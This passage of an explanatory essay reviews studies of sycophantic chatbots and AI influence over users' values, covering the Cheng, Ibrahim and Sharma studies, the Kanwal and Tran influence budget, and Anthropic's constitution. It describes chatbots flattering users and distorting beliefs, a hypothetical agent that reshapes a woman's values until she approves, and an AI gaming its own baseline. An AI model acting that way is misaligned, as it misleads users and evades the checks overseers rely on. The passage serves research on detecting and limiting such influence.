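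In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about one point more convinced that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

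Nobody could check who had been at fault in these conflicts, so some people may have been right to feel vindicated. But Cheng and colleagues found a larger effect when another 804 people imagined themselves in disputes where forum users had agreed that the person in their position was wrong. A flattering reply made these participants about two points surer that they were right.

This isn't yet self-validating modification. Most people presumably liked being agreed with before they used the chatbot, so it didn't have to change their standards to earn a good rating.

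*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment that assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Users of the sycophantic chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot can raise the standard by which people judge their friends. If so, using the chatbot changes people's standards in a way that makes the chatbot look better. But the effect was small, and users of the sycophantic chatbot were no surer of their views than users of the neutral one.

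In a separate study by the same team, 500 people tried all three chatbot styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Users may also penalise a chatbot for being candid. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective assistant 3.66 for respect on average and the most flattering version 4.47. Labels that warn users about flattery change what they think of the chatbot but not its effect on them, according to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026).

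### A million and a half real conversations

In experiments, people talk to chatbots that researchers have instructed to behave in a certain way. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use by having AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Both lead authors were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper.

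Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe risks of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had taken actions they later regretted, such as sending a message the chatbot had written. The researchers found no case in which the chatbot had distorted a user's values.

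That last result is hard to interpret because of how they defined distortion. They counted a change as distortion only if a user adopted a value from the conversation and later regretted or disavowed it because of the chatbot's influence. If she had thought it over and felt the new value was authentically hers, they counted the change as genuine moral learning. Signs of such learning included feeling clarity or relief, and saying "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me".

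Sharma and colleagues chose this definition because they think people must discover their own values, and they didn't want to decide for users which values were correct. But under this definition, an alteration counts as distortion only if the person doesn't come to approve of it. Ana feels relief, considers her love of the garden her own and regrets nothing, so hers would not count. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people can lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later, and that their study could examine only one conversation at a time.

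They also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average, so in this sample a thumbs-up was slight evidence that something might be wrong. Users who had actually come to believe something false also gave better ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where the chatbot had distorted users' values or actions, but the researchers identified those cases largely by the users' regret. Low ratings were therefore a sign of harm only when users could still see that something had gone wrong.

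These figures don't prove that users prefer to be misled, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that predicts which answers people will prefer, of the kind developers use in training. On 360 prompts written to invite bad answers, selecting the answers it scored highest did little to change how common bad answers were. Training on its scores therefore might not make the problem worse, but it wouldn't reliably fix it.

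These effects are a long way from engineered approval. Teng's chatbot changed average moral ratings by 0.5 to 1.5 points, while Ana's rating of the garden rose by eight. No system in these studies kept influencing people until they were glad to have been changed, and the researchers mostly asked what people thought of the chatbot rather than of the change. Even so, the studies show that satisfaction ratings can fail as a check long before an AI can control what satisfies people. A developer choosing by ratings would have picked Cheng's sycophantic chatbot over the more honest one. The researchers found the sycophantic chatbot's effects by measuring other things, such as willingness to apologise, and comparing its users with people who had talked to a different chatbot.

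### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting how far an AI may change people's preferences, whether or not they like the result. Like Carroll and colleagues, they write θ for the state of a person's preferences and assume that the AI can affect it. They compare her expected preferences under the AI's policy, π, with her expected preferences under a baseline policy, π₀:

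Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]).

Here E means the expected value, d is some measure of distance, and Δ(t) is how far the AI has moved her from the baseline path by time t. The AI must then respect two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t.

B is a budget for the total influence over the whole period, and δ is the greatest distance allowed at any one time.

Suppose Ana would keep rating the garden 2 if the AI left her alone, and we measure distance by the change in this rating. Over ten periods, let the budget be 5 and the maximum distance be 1.

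| Ana's rating of the garden | Greatest distance | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every period | 8 | 80 | No |
| 3 in every period | 1 | 10 | No, over budget |
| 2.5 in every period | 0.5 | 5 | Yes |

This calculation doesn't include Ana's gratitude, so the agent can't meet the limits by making her grateful. This is a major advantage over checks based on satisfaction.

Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but in their formula it limits the distance from the baseline. Ana's rating could jump from 1 to 3 overnight without ever being more than one point from the baseline of 2. To limit speed, they would have to compare each period with the one before.

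The formula also compares averages. If a man's baseline rating of the garden is 5, and an AI tosses a coin and makes him rate it either 1 or 9, his expected rating is still 5. The measured influence is therefore zero, although the AI is certain to change him drastically. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome before averaging would help.

Finally, what the budget allows depends on when the calculation starts. If a new budget begins each year from Ana as she is then, the AI can move her a little further every year. If the budget begins when she is already in the garden, the rescuer would exceed it by changing her back.

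### Who picks the baseline?

Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline could be what would happen if the AI interfered as little as possible. For an AI that teaches, they suggest a comparison with a human tutor, since a pupil who learned nothing would be a poor standard. They also say that leaving people alone is the wrong baseline if their lives are already heading towards addiction or violence. They leave open the choice of baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the budget.

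Whoever makes these choices largely decides which changes the AI may cause. Diana's AI trainer could encourage the tired woman scrolling through bad news to exercise if the baseline was an evening with a good human trainer, but it could do little to help her if the baseline was an evening on the sofa. A company could choose its competitors' chatbots as the baseline, which would let its own chatbot change people as much as theirs do. An AI that picked its own baseline could choose one in which Ana came to love the garden anyway.

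Even with an agreed baseline, someone has to estimate how Ana would have turned out if the agent had left her alone, which nobody can observe. Researchers can follow similar people who haven't used the AI, as they do in experiments, but this tells them more about averages than about any one person, and it won't be possible if everyone uses the AI. Given how often Keswani's participants changed their answers, a tight limit on how much one person's preferences may change might mostly be triggered by noise.

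Besides this limit, Kanwal and Tran require that the person not be too dissatisfied with how things went, judged by the preferences she has at the end. Ana meets this requirement fully, because the agent gave her those preferences. The person's preferences, from passing wants to lasting values, must also stay in reasonable harmony, and Ana's may be as harmonious as they have ever been. Finally, the AI must not increase the person's factual errors, and Ana's agent told her the truth.

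The last of the five requirements is that an AI should keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. This could rule out a garden with no gate. But an agent that has just installed Ana's preferences can be very sure what they are, so the requirement would restrain it least after the alteration. Only the requirement that limits influence clearly excludes what happened to her, and only if someone sets the baseline before the agent acts.

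### Asking what people care about

Another approach is to record people's values in more detail. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that a ranking of preferences doesn't show why someone prefers one thing to another. A person who scrolls through social media for three hours might value the companionship, or she might be hooked. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which record what a person cares about and how her values support one another.

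In a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, a value is what someone pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. An AI interviewer asked Americans how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. A participant might first say that the girl should follow the Bible and then, when asked why, say that the girl should have the chance to talk to mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judged whether a person grows wiser by moving from one such value to another. 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

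Interviewing people could expose a shallow alteration. If a recommender system has got a man hooked on quarrelling with strangers, he may admit in an interview that quarrelling isn't part of how he wants to live, which his clicks would not have shown.

Ana could answer more fully that she attends to the seasons and to the few people around her, and that her old life left no room for either. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value may be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, judged from the standpoint of the person or of her moral community. From Ana's standpoint, the garden corrects an omission. Her community might disagree, but the agent has altered them too, so their judgment is not a useful check.

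The interview itself may influence her. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form their preferences while answering questions about them, and an AI interviewer could suggest values that people then accept as their own. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question. Their models could make an altered person's values easier to inspect, but they don't yet show whether someone tampered with those values.

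### A developer's own rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave. It tells Claude not to manipulate people, which includes influencing them in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. It also discourages Claude from fostering reliance on itself that isn't in a person's interest, but accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it herself.

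The rule against manipulation concerns the method, so Ana's approval of the result doesn't satisfy it. The rule clearly forbids rewriting her values while she sleeps. It is less clear whether it forbids an AI from spending years showing her sound arguments chosen to lead her to the garden, because such arguments don't bypass her reasoning. The disclosure test may help, as long as the AI applies it beforehand. Ana's agent was willing to tell her everything once she was certain to be pleased, but it would have had more reason to keep quiet while she could still refuse.

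The rule about reliance is easier for an altered person to satisfy. If an AI had made Ana unable to enjoy a decision she took without it, she might reflect on this at length and fully endorse it. The rule protects her only if the reflection it requires is free of the AI's influence or is that of her earlier self. This makes no difference for the programmer who wants some code, because the programmer's earlier and present selves would agree.

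In most conversations, only Claude applies these rules, and the user may be unable to notice if it misapplies them. Sharma and colleagues' sample dates from the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so it can't show whether the published rules work. The researchers recommend interviewing users, following them across many conversations and running randomised trials. A randomised trial could record people's values before they first use the AI, and later compare them with people who have never used it.
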